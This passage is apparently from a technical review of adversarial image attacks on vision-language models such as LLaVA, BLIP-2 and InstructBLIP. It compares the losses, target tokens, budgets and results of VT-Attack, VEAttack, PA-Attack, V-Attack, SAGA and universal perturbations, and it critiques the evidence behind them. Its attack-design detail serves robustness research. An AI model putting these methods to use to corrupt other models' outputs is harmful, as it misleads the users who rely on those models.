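| InstructBLIP | 31.07 | 24.61 | 20.52 | 20.45 | 20.82 | 20.31 | 20.47 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 32.61 | 21.12 | – | 17.30 | 17.58 | 17.11 | – |

On LLaVA, the relation loss alone lowers the score by 11.36 points, and all three losses together lower it by 11.61. Adding the other two losses increases the drop by 0.25 points, or about 2%. Slight random noise changes the clean score by slightly more, 0.29 points.

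The results are similar on the other models. Combining all three losses beats the best single loss by about one point on Otter and LLaMA-Adapter-v2, and by less than half a point on three others besides LLaVA. On InstructBLIP, the combination is very slightly worse than the feature loss alone. Adding the semantics loss to the other two makes the attack a little weaker on OpenFlamingo and InstructBLIP. Wang and colleagues give no error margins, so many of these differences could be chance.

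They report that the relation loss is usually the strongest of the three, and it beats the feature loss on six of the eight models. However, the gap is larger than a quarter of a point only on Otter, and the feature loss is stronger on InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. Small differences are expected from the algebra, because the two losses differ only in their reference point. Most of VT-Attack's strength comes from computing a loss on the patch tokens, not from the choice of loss.

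There is little evidence that the relation loss fixes a weakness in the feature loss. The evidence is mainly a plot of one image's tokens made with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. In that plot, some tokens moved by the feature loss still lay near their original clusters. But t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances between separate groups, so the plot cannot show how far the tokens moved in the encoder's own space. Another t-SNE plot does help explain the semantics loss's weaker result on LLaVA. The semantics loss left the patch tokens fairly close to their clean positions, while the other two losses moved them away almost completely.

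The end-to-end attack looks surprisingly weak here, because Schlarmann and Hein had already reduced OpenFlamingo's captions to the CIDEr level of mismatched ones with half this budget. The difference may arise partly because CIDEr and CLIP scores respond to different errors. In the LLaVA examples that Wang and colleagues print, the end-to-end attack changes details but stays near the subject. A white dog on grass becomes a large dog walking through snow, and a row of police cars becomes two green police cars. Such captions share few phrases with the human ones, which lowers CIDEr, but mentioning the dog or the cars still raises their CLIP scores. Wang and colleagues may also have run the attack with less effective settings.

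VT-Attack also worked on two models that were new at the time. It lowered the CLIP score from 32.17 to 20.43 on InternLM-XComposer2-7B and from 32.57 to 19.94 on Honeybee-7B, while the end-to-end attack left both scores above 25.

VT-Attack grew stronger against LLaVA as the perturbation budget rose from 1/255 to 8/255, but budgets above 8/255 did not reliably help. More steps strengthened the attack until about step 800. On the later LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack is much weaker at small budgets. Mei and colleagues found that it left a COCO CIDEr score of 50.8 at 2/255, compared with 12.2 at 4/255.

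### What score an unrelated caption receives

An unrelated caption scores above zero, so a CLIP score of 20 is hard to interpret without knowing that baseline. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), who introduced this metric in *CLIPScore*, observed cosine similarities between about 0 and 0.4 for images and captions, and never a negative one. They multiplied these values by 2.5 to spread them between 0 and 1. The figures from Wang and colleagues appear to be the plain cosine similarity multiplied by 100, so a perfect description would score in the thirties.

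Waheed and An (2025), in *Image Embedding Sampling Method for Diverse Captioning*, measured the lower end of the scale by pairing images with captions their own captioning system had written for other images. Each caption made sense but described the wrong picture.

| CLIP score | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| Captions of other images | 17.77 | 17.54 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 30.08 | 29.54 |
| Human captions | 30.33 | 30.87 |

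An unrelated caption scores 17.77. VT-Attack lowered LLaVA's score by about four-fifths of the difference between its clean score and 17.77, and the end-to-end attack lowered it by half of that difference. Otter, OpenFlamingo and mPLUG-Owl2 ended slightly below 17.77, so their captions described the images no better than captions of other pictures would.

These fractions are rough. Waheed and An scored with CLIP ViT-B/32, but Wang and colleagues do not name the version they used, and Hessel and colleagues warn that the range of similarities may differ between versions. The two papers also used photographs from different collections. Still, the clean scores in both lie near 30, which suggests the scales are close.

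Wang and colleagues compared each caption with the clean image, so the perturbation cannot affect the scoring model directly. The score can still miss small mistakes. Hessel and colleagues tested it on 32,000 pairs of captions in which one caption had a single wrong item, such as a bicycle in place of a motorcycle. The correct caption scored higher in 87.2% of pairs. An 11-point drop in the average score must therefore reflect much larger errors than an occasional wrong noun.

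### Success on different types of question

A caption tests only whether the model recognises the main contents of a picture. The human-scored test, which Wang and colleagues ran only on Otter, covers more than captions. They wrote ten prompts for each of three tasks: short captions, general questions such as whether the image contains any vehicles, and detailed descriptions.

| Success rate on Otter (%) | Short captions | General questions | Detailed descriptions |
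|---|---|---|---|
| Slight random noise | 8.9 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| End-to-end | 81.2 | 13.7 | 17.4 |
| Semantics | 86.0 | 31.5 | 65.7 |
| Feature | 88.4 | 69.8 | 78.4 |
| Relation | 89.2 | 71.1 | 77.2 |
| Feature + relation | 89.8 | 72.3 | 80.6 |
| All three | 91.4 | 71.5 | 82.8 |

The table shows a much larger gap between the losses than the caption scores do. On short captions, the semantics loss comes within about three points of the feature and relation losses, but on general questions it succeeds less than half as often as either. A caption mentions only the main things in a picture, so an attack can push the class token away from the caption and still leave enough detail in the patch tokens to answer a question about shoes or animals. The feature and relation losses act on every patch token and damage the detail along with the main subject.

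The combination again adds little. Including the semantics loss raises success by about two points on short captions and detailed descriptions and lowers it by about one point on general questions.

The general questions probably understate how much of the image the attack has destroyed. Eight of the ten ask whether something is present, and another asks for the number of pens. For a typical photograph, the correct answer to several of these is "no" or "none", so a model that can no longer tell what the image shows can still be right by default. Wang and colleagues do not state how many images they tested, how many people judged the answers, or whether the judges knew which attack had produced each one. Substantial judging errors would erase gaps of one or two points in the table, but not the large ones.

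### Complex pictures

The best argument for keeping the semantics loss is that, in a test on LLaVA, it stayed about equally successful as images became more complex, while the feature and relation losses became less successful. Wang and colleagues measured complexity by counting the segments found in each image by the Segment Anything Model, a program that outlines the objects and regions in a photograph.

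They suggest that a complex picture has more intricate information in its patch tokens, which makes that information harder to destroy, while its overall meaning may be no more complicated than that of a plain picture. For example, a street full of people and signs can still have a five-word caption. The semantics loss did not become less successful on complex pictures, which counts against another explanation, that a crowded scene gives a wrong caption more chances to be right by accident. That would have reduced the success of all three losses.

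This is a reason to expect the combined attack to hold up better on crowded photographs. The analysis covers the three losses separately, so it does not measure the benefit of combining them, and the average scores suggest that this benefit is small.

### Uncertain replies and repeated words

Wang and colleagues also examined how confident the models were in their replies, using perplexity. For a reply of N tokens,

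perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log Pr(yₗ | y₁ … yₗ₋₁, image, prompt) )

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. A perplexity of 1 would mean that it assigned every token a probability of 1.

| Perplexity of the reply | Clean | Semantics | Feature | Relation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 1.716 | 2.165 | 4.287 | 4.580 | 4.505 |
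| BLIP-2 | 2.443 | 3.261 | 2.999 | 3.026 | 3.013 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 (no semantics loss) | 1.973 | – | 2.362 | 2.376 | 2.528 |

LLaVA's output tokens had an average probability of 58% on clean images and 22% under VT-Attack. The models always chose the most probable token, so under attack even LLaVA's top choice usually had a low probability. A model's uncertainty is a poor measure of how wrong its description is. BLIP-2's average probability fell much less, from 41% to 33%, although its captions ended with almost the same CLIP score as LLaVA's. On BLIP-2, the semantics loss raised perplexity the most but damaged the captions slightly less than the other losses did.

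The printed examples illustrate LLaVA's uncertainty. In four of the ten additional LLaVA cases, the model repeated a few words, such as "the question, the question", instead of describing the picture. Pictures of a hummingbird on a branch and a pair of sneakers in a box both produced such replies. LLaVA broke down in a similar way even when the question was unrelated to the picture. The other six of the ten replies were fluent but wrong. Four of those six described a person, usually holding something, but none of the four pictures showed a person holding anything of the kind.

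None of the ten cases for MiniGPT-4 or the ten for mPLUG-Owl2 collapsed into repetition. Given an image of a man and a woman on a sailboat, MiniGPT-4 described a dog sitting on a bench. mPLUG-Owl2 described a bridge as a pair of trousers. Some replies kept part of the original content. For example, a man with a bicycle on his head became a person riding a bicycle along a path. Wang and colleagues selected these examples, so the examples don't show how common each kind of failure is.

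Different models also gave different wrong descriptions of the same altered image, even when they shared an encoder. Wang and colleagues infer that the damaged tokens do not carry a strong alternative meaning, since models given the same false content should produce similar descriptions. An untargeted loss would not be expected to create such content, because it pushes the tokens away from their original values without pushing them toward a particular target.

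## Which tokens to attack, and how to measure the damage

VT-Attack's loss on the class token did less damage than either of its losses on the patch tokens, especially on questions about detail. Several other attacks used only the class token. They took their loss from attacks on CLIP as an image classifier, where the class token is the only image vector used.

### Attacks inherited from CLIP classification

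CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its class token with the vectors of short captions, one for each category, such as "a photo of a sheep", and picking the category whose caption is most similar. An attacker who wants a wrong category only has to move the class token away from the correct caption's vector.

Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B with images altered using CLIP's two encoders, without the language model's gradients. They used 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. To measure the damage, they asked LLaVA to caption each image, then used that caption to search for the image's human captions among those of the whole test set. The attack cut LLaVA's success from 36.6% to 13.1%, a relative drop of 64%. When CLIP searched with its own image vector, its success fell from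 57.7% to 10.4%, a relative drop of 82%.

LLaVA also kept much of its ability to answer questions. In one example, the attack pushed a picture of two sheep away from the caption "a photo of a sheep", and LLaVA misdescribed the picture but still answered questions about other things in it. On ScienceQA, the attacks reduced CLIP's search accuracy to below 1%, while LLaVA and two other models lost less than 7% of their accuracy. Part of that resilience may come from the written context that ScienceQA supplies with many questions.

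LLaVA discards the class token, so an attack on that token can only work indirectly, by changing the patch tokens. This is true even of attacks whose loss uses no caption, such as AttackVLM-ii, which lowers the cosine similarity between the altered and the clean class token.

### VEAttack's loss

VEAttack, which Mei and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, aims at the patch tokens directly. If uᵢ is a clean patch token, vᵢ is the altered token at the same position and n is the number of patch tokens, PGD maximises

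L = −(1/n) Σᵢ cos(vᵢ, uᵢ)

The loss is −1 on the clean image. It reaches 0 if every token is perpendicular to its original direction, and 1 if every token points the opposite way. The attacker needs no caption, text encoder or clustering.

Mei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for preferring the patch tokens. They trace a change of length Δ in the class token back through one attention layer and then forward to the patch tokens.

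The class token leaving the layer is the incoming class token plus a matrix W_V times a weighted average of all n + 1 incoming vectors. Mei and colleagues assume that the attention weights are nearly uniform, about 1/(n + 1) each, and that W_V hardly changes a vector's length. Under these assumptions, the backpropagated gradient changes the incoming class token by about Δ and each incoming patch token by only about Δ/(n + 1).

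Going forwards, each patch token receives a change of at most about Δ/(n + 1) from the altered class token, the same again from the other altered patch tokens, and the same again from its own altered input. Each one therefore changes by at most 3Δ/(n + 1). The combined length of n such changes is √n times the length of one, so the total is at most

√n · 3Δ/(n + 1) ≈ 3Δ/√n

This is 0.19Δ for the 256 tokens of a 224-pixel image and 0.125Δ for the 576 tokens of a 336-pixel image.

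The constant 3 is slightly too low. The full expression is 2σ + σ², where σ is the largest factor by which W_V can stretch a vector. Mei and colleagues measured σ = 1.23 in the encoder's last layer, which makes the constant about 4 and the two ratios 0.25 and 0.17.

The assumption of near-uniform attention matters much more. Suppose every patch token gave a tenth of its attention to the class token. Each of the 576 patch tokens would then change by about 0.1Δ from that source alone, and together they would change by 2.4Δ, so the layer would amplify the damage instead of reducing it. These weights are invented, but real attention is uneven too. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same group, found that the class token gives far more attention to some patches than to others. Hiding the half of the patch tokens with the least attention also hurt LLaVA less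 than hiding a random half.

Restricting the calculation to one layer probably also makes the ratio too small. Most of the change in that calculation enters through the incoming class token. But at the first layer the class token is the same fixed vector for every image, and an attacker can only change pixels, so every change in the final class token must have come through the patch tokens somewhere in the encoder's 24 layers. Mei and colleagues extend their result to the full encoder by assuming that changes keep the same size through the earlier layers.

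Their third assumption may have the opposite effect, understating the benefit of attacking the patch tokens directly. They compare an attack that moves the class token by Δ with one that moves all the patch tokens by a combined Δ. Real attackers have equal pixel budgets, which need not produce equal movement. If each of 576 patch tokens moved as far as the class token, their combined movement would be 24Δ. The formula therefore explains why damage might shrink before it reaches the patch tokens, but it gives a poor estimate of how much.

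### Class token against patch tokens in practice

The experiments are better evidence. Mei and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B with the same cosine loss on different tokens.

| Loss computed on | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 | POPE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 115.5 | 115.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
| Class token | 43.6 | 25.5 | 50.0 | 59.1 |
| Both | 22.0 | 10.5 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
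| Patch tokens | 10.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 | 42.8 |

The class-token attack is weaker than the patch-token attack on every test, but at 4/255 it still cuts the caption score by 78%, so it must damage the patch tokens substantially. Adding the class token to the patch-token loss weakens the attack. At some pixels the class-token term determines the direction of the step, and a step in that direction may have little effect on the tokens LLaVA reads.

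A class-token attack loses most of its disadvantage when the model uses the class token. Zhang and colleagues describe InstructBLIP's encoder as passing 257 vectors to the Q-Former, which means 256 patch tokens and the class token. MiniGPT-4 has the same kind of encoder and Q-Former. On that model, with a budget of 8/255, the class-token attack AttackVLM-ii lowered COCO CIDEr from 94.0 to 5.4. VEAttack lowered it to 10.0 in Mei and colleagues' results table, or 13.7 in their text. VEAttack did slightly better on three of the four other caption scores, so the two attacks were about equally strong.

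### Cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and KL divergence

Changing the distance measure affects VEAttack more than changing which tokens it targets. Mei and colleagues tried three measures, computing the loss on LLaVA-1.5-7B's patch tokens each time.

| Measure | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 | POPE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 46.9 | 39.6 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 64.3 |
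| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | 70.0 | 34.3 | 59.4 | 33.2 | 60.5 |
| Cosine similarity | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 38.4 | 42.8 |

At 4/255, the patch-token attack with Euclidean distance is weaker than the class-token attack with cosine similarity, so attacking the right tokens is not enough.

Euclidean distance depends on changes in a token's length as well as its direction, while cosine similarity depends only on direction. If a token moves from (1,0) to (3,0), its squared distance from the original is 4, but its cosine similarity is still 1 because it points the same way. If it moves to (0,1) instead, the squared distance is only 2, but the cosine similarity falls to 0. The first move is therefore better for an attack that maximizes Euclidean distance, and the second for one that minimizes cosine similarity.

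Mei and colleagues suggest that a Euclidean attack may mostly change a few components of each token, which the projector may largely ignore. Similarly, one token that moves very far can dominate a sum of squared distances, whereas no token can add more than 2/n to the cosine loss. Once a token has turned far enough, turning others increases the cosine loss more. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

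To use KL divergence, the attacker must first convert each token's components into positive numbers that add up to 1. KL divergence is the weakest measure on captions at 2/255 but the strongest on VQAv2 at 4/255, where it lowers accuracy to 33.2, compared with 38.4 for cosine similarity. This contradicts Mei and colleagues' claim that cosine similarity was best on every test.

### VEAttack and VT-Attack on the same model

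VT-Attack measures damage with squared distance or KL divergence, so the choice of measure could account for much of the difference between the two attacks. The number of steps complicates the comparison. The VEAttack paper gives VT-Attack its usual 1,000 steps and VEAttack 100. The PA-Attack paper repeats the test with 150 steps for VT-Attack. These are the scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255:

| Test | Clean | VT-Attack, 1,000 steps | VT-Attack, 150 steps | VEAttack, 100 steps |
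|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 12.2 | 29.5 | 7.1 |
| Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 77.5 | 12.3 | 19.9 | 6.3 |
| TextVQA (accuracy) | 37.1 | 10.0 | 16.1 | 10.1 |
| VQAv2 (accuracy) | 74.5 | 21.4 | 28.3 | 38.4 |
| POPE (F1) | 84.5 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 42.8 |

VEAttack is stronger than VT-Attack on captions and on POPE, with a tenth of the steps. The two are equally strong on TextVQA if VT-Attack runs for its full 1,000 steps. On VQAv2, VT-Attack is clearly stronger, even with 150 steps. With a perturbation limit of 2/255, VEAttack is stronger on all five tests. On COCO, for example, the model scores 10.8 under VEAttack and 50.8 under VT-Attack, where a lower score means a stronger attack.

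VT-Attack with 150 steps leaves scores similar to those of the plain KL loss with 100 steps, which are 34.3 on COCO, 33.2 on VQAv2 and 60.5 on POPE. The scores are closer at 2/255, where the two attacks leave 66.8 and 70.0 on COCO, and 60.1 and 59.4 on VQAv2. This suggests that the test of VT-Attack used KL divergence, and that KL divergence explains more of the attack's behaviour than its relation and semantics losses do.

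VT-Attack's advantage on VQAv2 may come from replies that don't answer the question. A model that ignored the picture and guessed sensibly from the question would probably score above 21, but VT-Attack sometimes makes LLaVA repeat a few words, which scores zero even on a yes-or-no question. These replies would lower the POPE score less if the scoring program counts any reply without "no" or "not" as "yes", as LLaVA's own program does. A model that always answers "yes" scores about 67 on POPE, not far above VT-Attack's 60.

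VT-Attack is also stronger than VEAttack on LLaVA-1.5-13B, where it lowers VQAv2 accuracy to 21.0, compared with 37.6 for VEAttack. On OpenFlamingo-9B, VEAttack is stronger, lowering accuracy to 32.8, compared with 37.0 for VT-Attack. Averaging over the three models hides this difference, and some of the averages that Mei and colleagues print are wrong. The POPE averages for AttackVLM-ii, 49.3 and 45.0, are the same as its VQAv2 averages. Its POPE scores on the individual models average 62.0 and 55.8, so it is weaker than VEAttack on POPE, although the printed averages make it look stronger.

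### Losses after the encoder and inside it

VEAttack and VT-Attack compute their losses on the encoder's output. QAVA computes its loss one step later, on the Q-Former's output. On VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people, each paired with one question, QAVA lowered accuracy from 33.1 to 10.7 using ten random questions. An end-to-end attack that used the actual question for each photograph lowered it to 10.5. QAVA images made on InstructBLIP worked less well on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has a different encoder and no Q-Former. They lowered its accuracy only from 78.3 to 64.7, even with two techniques added to help them transfer.

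*Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) computes the loss within the encoder's layers. It also seeks a universal perturbation, a single δ meant to work when added to any image.

In self-attention, each token produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key sets the attention weight between them. The layer uses these weights to average the values, so the values carry the content that passes from token to token. Kim and colleagues made universal perturbations that disrupted one of these components at a time, in different parts of the encoder. They measured how often LLaVA-1.5 changed its answer when asked for the main object in a picture.

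| Layers whose values the loss used | Changed answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Early | 65.5 |
| Middle | 93.6 |
| Late | 36.2 |
| All | 21.8 |

The layer attacked mattered more than the component. A loss on the attention weights of the middle layers changed 88.3% of answers, far more than a loss on the values of the late layers. On InstructBLIP, attacks on the middle layers' queries, keys or values each succeeded between 91% and 94% of the time.

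Kim and colleagues conclude that the late layers are robust, but their results may reflect how hard each loss is to optimise more than how robust the layers are. A perturbation that disrupts the middle layers also changes what the late layers receive, so a perturbation that scores well on the late-layer loss probably exists. PGD-style optimisation may fail to find it when the same perturbation has to work on every image.

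The final attack used the values from layers 14 to 17 of CLIP and a perturbation trained on 200,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255. It lowered the VQAv2 accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B from 80.0 to 0.3, while a universal perturbation with a loss on the encoder's output lowered it only to 72.1. Training the perturbation requires a large set of images, but applying it takes one addition per picture.

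An accuracy of 0.3% is too low to be the result of guessing. LLaVA-1.5 also scored 0.7% on ScienceQA, where random choices among the listed answers would often be right, so it must nearly always have failed to give a usable answer. Its accuracy on POPE was about 50%, as would be expected if the scoring program counted every unusable reply as "yes". Other models did not fail in this way. The corresponding perturbations left InstructBLIP with an accuracy of 46.8% on VQAv2 and Qwen2.5-VL with 42.8%. On Qwen2.5-VL, a loss on the encoder's output lowered accuracy almost as much, to 45.7%.

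### Giving the tokens a direction and a weight

VEAttack pushes each token away from its original direction without giving it a target, and it weights all tokens equally. PA-Attack, by Mei, Wang and colleagues, sets a target and gives more weight to the more important tokens.

The attacker first encodes 3,000 COCO photographs and sorts them into 20 clusters by their patch tokens. Averaging the tokens within a cluster, position by position, gives a prototype, a full set of patch tokens that represents no particular photograph. For each image under attack, the attacker chooses the least similar prototype and maximises

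L = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ [ −cos(vᵢ, uᵢ) + cos(vᵢ, pᵢ) ]

The first term is VEAttack's loss, and the second rewards movement towards the prototype's token pᵢ. Before scaling, the weight wᵢ is e^(20a), where a is the share of the class token's attention that goes to patch i in a middle layer of the encoder. A patch with 10% of the attention therefore counts about seven times as much as one with almost none. The attack shifts the attention, so after 50 steps the attacker recomputes the weights and runs another 100 steps.

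On LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255, PA-Attack lowers COCO CIDEr to 4.1, compared with VEAttack's 7.1. Both scores are so low that the difference hardly matters. PA-Attack's advantage is more useful on question answering, where it lowers TextVQA accuracy to 5.1 and VQAv2 accuracy to 32.5, compared with 10.1 and 38.4 for VEAttack. VT-Attack still does more damage on VQAv2, even with 150 steps.

An ablation shows that some of the improvement comes from the extra steps. The figures are the percentage of the clean score that each version removed.

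| Version | COCO | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEAttack's loss, 100 steps | 93.8 | 72.8 | 48.4 |
| VEAttack's loss, 150 steps | 94.8 | 77.9 | 48.8 |
| With prototype and weights, 150 steps | 96.2 | 81.1 | 54.4 |
| With weights recomputed after 50 steps | 96.5 | 86.3 | 56.4 |

The extra steps account for over a third of the gain on TextVQA but almost none of the gain on VQAv2. The clustering seems to contribute little, since moving towards the farthest prototype removed 82.9% of the clean score on average and moving towards a simple mean of the sample images removed 81.8%. With no target, the attack removed 78.1%, and moving towards the most similar photograph lowered that to 61.4%. An untargeted attack evidently works better when it moves towards a target, provided that the target is unlike the original picture.

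### Changing one object

*V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the more specific goal of making a model report a cat where the picture shows a dog, without changing the rest of the description. It argues that patch tokens are poor targets for this because self-attention has mixed information from the whole picture into each of them, so it targets the value vectors of the encoder's last layer instead. In the paper's comparison with the word "dog", the best-matching value vector had a similarity of 0.28 and the best-matching patch token 0.22.

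The attack finds the value vectors that match "dog" most closely, then makes them less similar to "dog" and more similar to "cat". It uses a perturbation budget of 16/255 and several versions of CLIP as substitutes for the victim's encoder, so it is a black-box attack on most of its targets. Across LLaVA, InternVL, DeepSeek-VL and GPT-4o, it scored 0.567 on captions, compared with 0.450 for the best earlier attack. A score of 1 means that every attempt succeeded, and a partial change counts as half a success.

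To isolate the effect of the value vectors, Nie and colleagues built a version that attacks all the patch tokens with the same substitute models and random cropping. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it scored 0.388 against LLaVA, while V-Attack scored 0.471. V-Attack also beat a version that attacked only the patch tokens matching the source word, which is better evidence that the value vectors themselves help.

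Kim and colleagues found the last layers' values hard to disrupt, while Nie and colleagues found them the best place to attack. The results are compatible because the goals differ. To change the model's output from "dog" to "cat", the attacker has to compare image vectors with words, and CLIP's training makes that comparison meaningful only near the end of the encoder. An attacker who only wants to cause damage doesn't need that comparison and can intervene earlier.

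Attention can also guide the choice of pixels. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced SAGA, a black-box attack designed to make a model describe an unrelated scene. Earlier attacks of this kind altered randomly chosen regions. SAGA uses an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to caption the original image and records which regions receive the most attention. It alters those regions first, then less prominent ones, over 300 steps in total with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

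On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the ordering hardly helped. SAGA succeeded on 67% of images, compared with 65% for the best earlier attack. The gain was larger on Gemini 3 Pro, where success rose from 25% to 35%. On GPT-5.6 Luna, SAGA reached only 12%. At each step, SAGA's loss compares the target sentence with CLIP's class token for a small part of the image. The class token is therefore still useful to an attacker who wants to specify the wrong description in words, even when the victim model doesn't use it.

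## What the projector does to a damaged token

VEAttack and VT-Attack compute their losses on the encoder's output, but the projector converts that output before it reaches the language model. LLaVA's developers trained the projector to pass on whatever helps the language model describe pictures, so it might weaken damage in directions that have little effect on the projector's output.

### A lower bound for a linear projector

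Mei and colleagues argue that the damage always gets through. Their proof covers a projector with a single linear layer, like that of the first LLaVA. In a 7B model, such a layer turns a patch token v of 1,024 numbers into h = Wv, where W is a matrix of 4,096 × 1,024 weights. If an attack changes v by Δv, the output changes by

Δh = W(v + Δv) − Wv = WΔv

How much W stretches or shrinks a change depends on the change's direction. The singular values of W are its stretching factors along 1,024 perpendicular directions. If σ_min is the smallest of them, then for every Δv

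|Δh| ≥ σ_min · |Δv|

Suppose a small projector sends (a, b) to (3a, 0.5b, 0). Its singular values are 3 and 0.5. It stretches the change (10, 0) to length 30 and shrinks the change (0, 10) to length 5, and it cannot shrink any change of length 10 to less than 5.

The projector treats each token separately, so the same bound holds for the combined change in all the tokens. The bound is useful only if σ_min is above zero, which is possible in LLaVA because the projector's output is wider than its input, so it can preserve every direction. Mei and colleagues measured a smallest singular value of about 0.597 on LLaVA-1.5-7B. By their argument, a change of length 10 before the projector has a length of at least 5.97 after it.

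This bound rules out complete removal of the damage but still allows substantial filtering. For example, a projector could scale a token's useful content by a factor of 5 and the damage by only 0.597. That would satisfy the bound and make the damage about eight times smaller relative to the content.

### Two layers with a nonlinearity between them

The measurement comes from LLaVA-1.5, whose projector is not linear. It computes

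h = W₂ · GELU(W₁v + b₁) + b₂

GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If an attack moves one component from −4 to −8, GELU's output changes by only about 0.0001. Damage that only makes negative components more negative therefore nearly disappears, whatever the singular values of W₁ and W₂, so the linear bound does not cover this projector.

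Mei and colleagues do not say which layer the value 0.597 describes. It is more likely the first, because the second layer's weight matrix, W₂, is square (4,096 × 4,096), and large square matrices usually have at least one singular value close to zero. If W₂ does, the second layer can also remove some changes.

The projector is still unlikely to erase an attack completely. W₁ spreads 1,024 numbers over 4,096 components, so an erased change would have to fall almost entirely on components where GELU is flat. For a small change, one could use the smallest singular value of W₂DW₁, where D holds the slope of GELU at each component, to calculate a lower bound on the change in the projector's output. This bound would differ between tokens and would not apply to large changes.

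Mei and colleagues directly measured how much an attack changed the tokens on both sides of the projector, which is better evidence than the proof. On both sides, the change grew with the perturbation budget and was much smaller when the attack targeted the class token than when it targeted the patch tokens.

### Why a large change may do little harm

A large change in the visual tokens also need not change the answer. The Euclidean version of VEAttack maximises the distance used in the bound, yet it did far less damage than the cosine version. One likely reason is that language models rescale their vectors before each layer's calculations, which cancels part of any change in length.

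Mei and colleagues found that the damage from VEAttack levelled off once the allowed pixel change reached about 8/255, close to where VT-Attack stopped improving. They conjecture that a gap between the encoder's output and the projected tokens causes this. If so, the change before the projector should keep growing as the pixel budget rises while the change after it levels off, but in their measurements both grew.

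A simpler explanation is that little was left to damage. At a budget of 4/255, VEAttack had already lowered the caption score to 7.1, not far above the score of about 3 for captions of the wrong images. Doubling the budget and halving the number of steps lowered it only to 5.5. TextVQA accuracy fell only from 10.1 to 9.4, and some of the remaining correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

### BLIP-2's conflicting results

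The Q-Former in BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 can filter out more damage than LLaVA's projector can. Its 32 learned vectors, called queries, gather information from the encoder's output through attention, and only the 32 results go on to the language model. This compression must discard some changes to the encoder's output, so no bound like the one for a linear projector can hold for every change. But the attacker chooses the change, and can still succeed if enough of it reaches the language model.

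Liu and Lao (2026) found apparently complete filtering in BLIP-2. In *VisInject*, they compared its replies to clean and altered photographs in 2,205 pairs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and detected no change in any pair. The same procedure changed 98.6% to 100% of replies from three models without a Q-Former.

VT-Attack had the opposite result with half the budget. It lowered BLIP-2's CLIP score from 30.44 to 20.32, while slight random noise lowered it only to 30.29. The attack moved the score about four-fifths of the way to that of an unrelated caption, and its effect on InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA was much the same. These results give no sign that the Q-Former helped, but they do not isolate the projector's effect, because the Q-Former models also have a different encoder from LLaVA's. Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the connecting modules they tested could rebuild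 the lost content.

The two experiments produced their perturbations very differently. Wang and colleagues optimised theirs directly on BLIP-2's own encoder. Liu and Lao used three steps:

1. They optimised an artificial image over 2,000 steps to make a group of two to four models, always including BLIP-2, produce a chosen phrase.
2. They passed this image through AnyAttack, a pretrained network that encodes an image with a version of CLIP and decodes the result into a faint noise pattern.
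3. They added the noise to ordinary photographs and asked each model about them.

BLIP-2 therefore never received the image its gradients had helped to shape. Liu and Lao suggest three reasons the attack failed. First, AnyAttack's decoder may have removed the part of the signal that affected BLIP-2. Second, the photographs may have lost much of their noise when the software shrank them from 448 to 224 pixels a side for BLIP-2, before the Q-Former compressed them further. Averaging a block of four pixels cancels the noise completely if two have moved up by 16 steps and two down by 16. Third, the other models' gradients may have outweighed BLIP-2's in the first step.

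Giving BLIP-2 the artificial image directly would test the first explanation. If its replies changed, the decoder would be the likely cause. Liu and Lao did not run this test, but elsewhere in the paper they credit the Q-Former with filtering out the perturbation and suggest that such a bottleneck might provide robustness without extra training. VT-Attack's result shows that a Q-Former does not protect against a perturbation made for the model's own encoder.

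A Q-Former doesn't reliably block perturbations made for other models. Mei and colleagues made attack images on OpenAI's CLIP with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on three models with different encoders. The COCO CIDEr score of MiniGPT-4, the one with BLIP-2's encoder and a Q-Former, fell 43%, from 96.7 to 55.2, while mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL each lost less than 6%.

The exact zero in Liu and Lao's results is also suspicious, because noise of this size should change the wording of at least a few captions. Their automatic score compares the two replies with each other, not with the picture. If BLIP-2 gave an empty or stock reply to many of the questions, the score would show no change even if the attack had damaged the visual tokens. The 2,205 pairs also came from only seven photographs, each combined with 21 noise patterns and 15 questions.

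### Using the Q-Former to make an attack

An attacker can also use a Q-Former to design a targeted attack. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Intermediate Projector Guided Attack (IPGA). Developers train a Q-Former in two stages, first on images and captions and then with a particular language model. IPGA uses the Q-Former from the end of the first stage, before it is specialised for any one language model.

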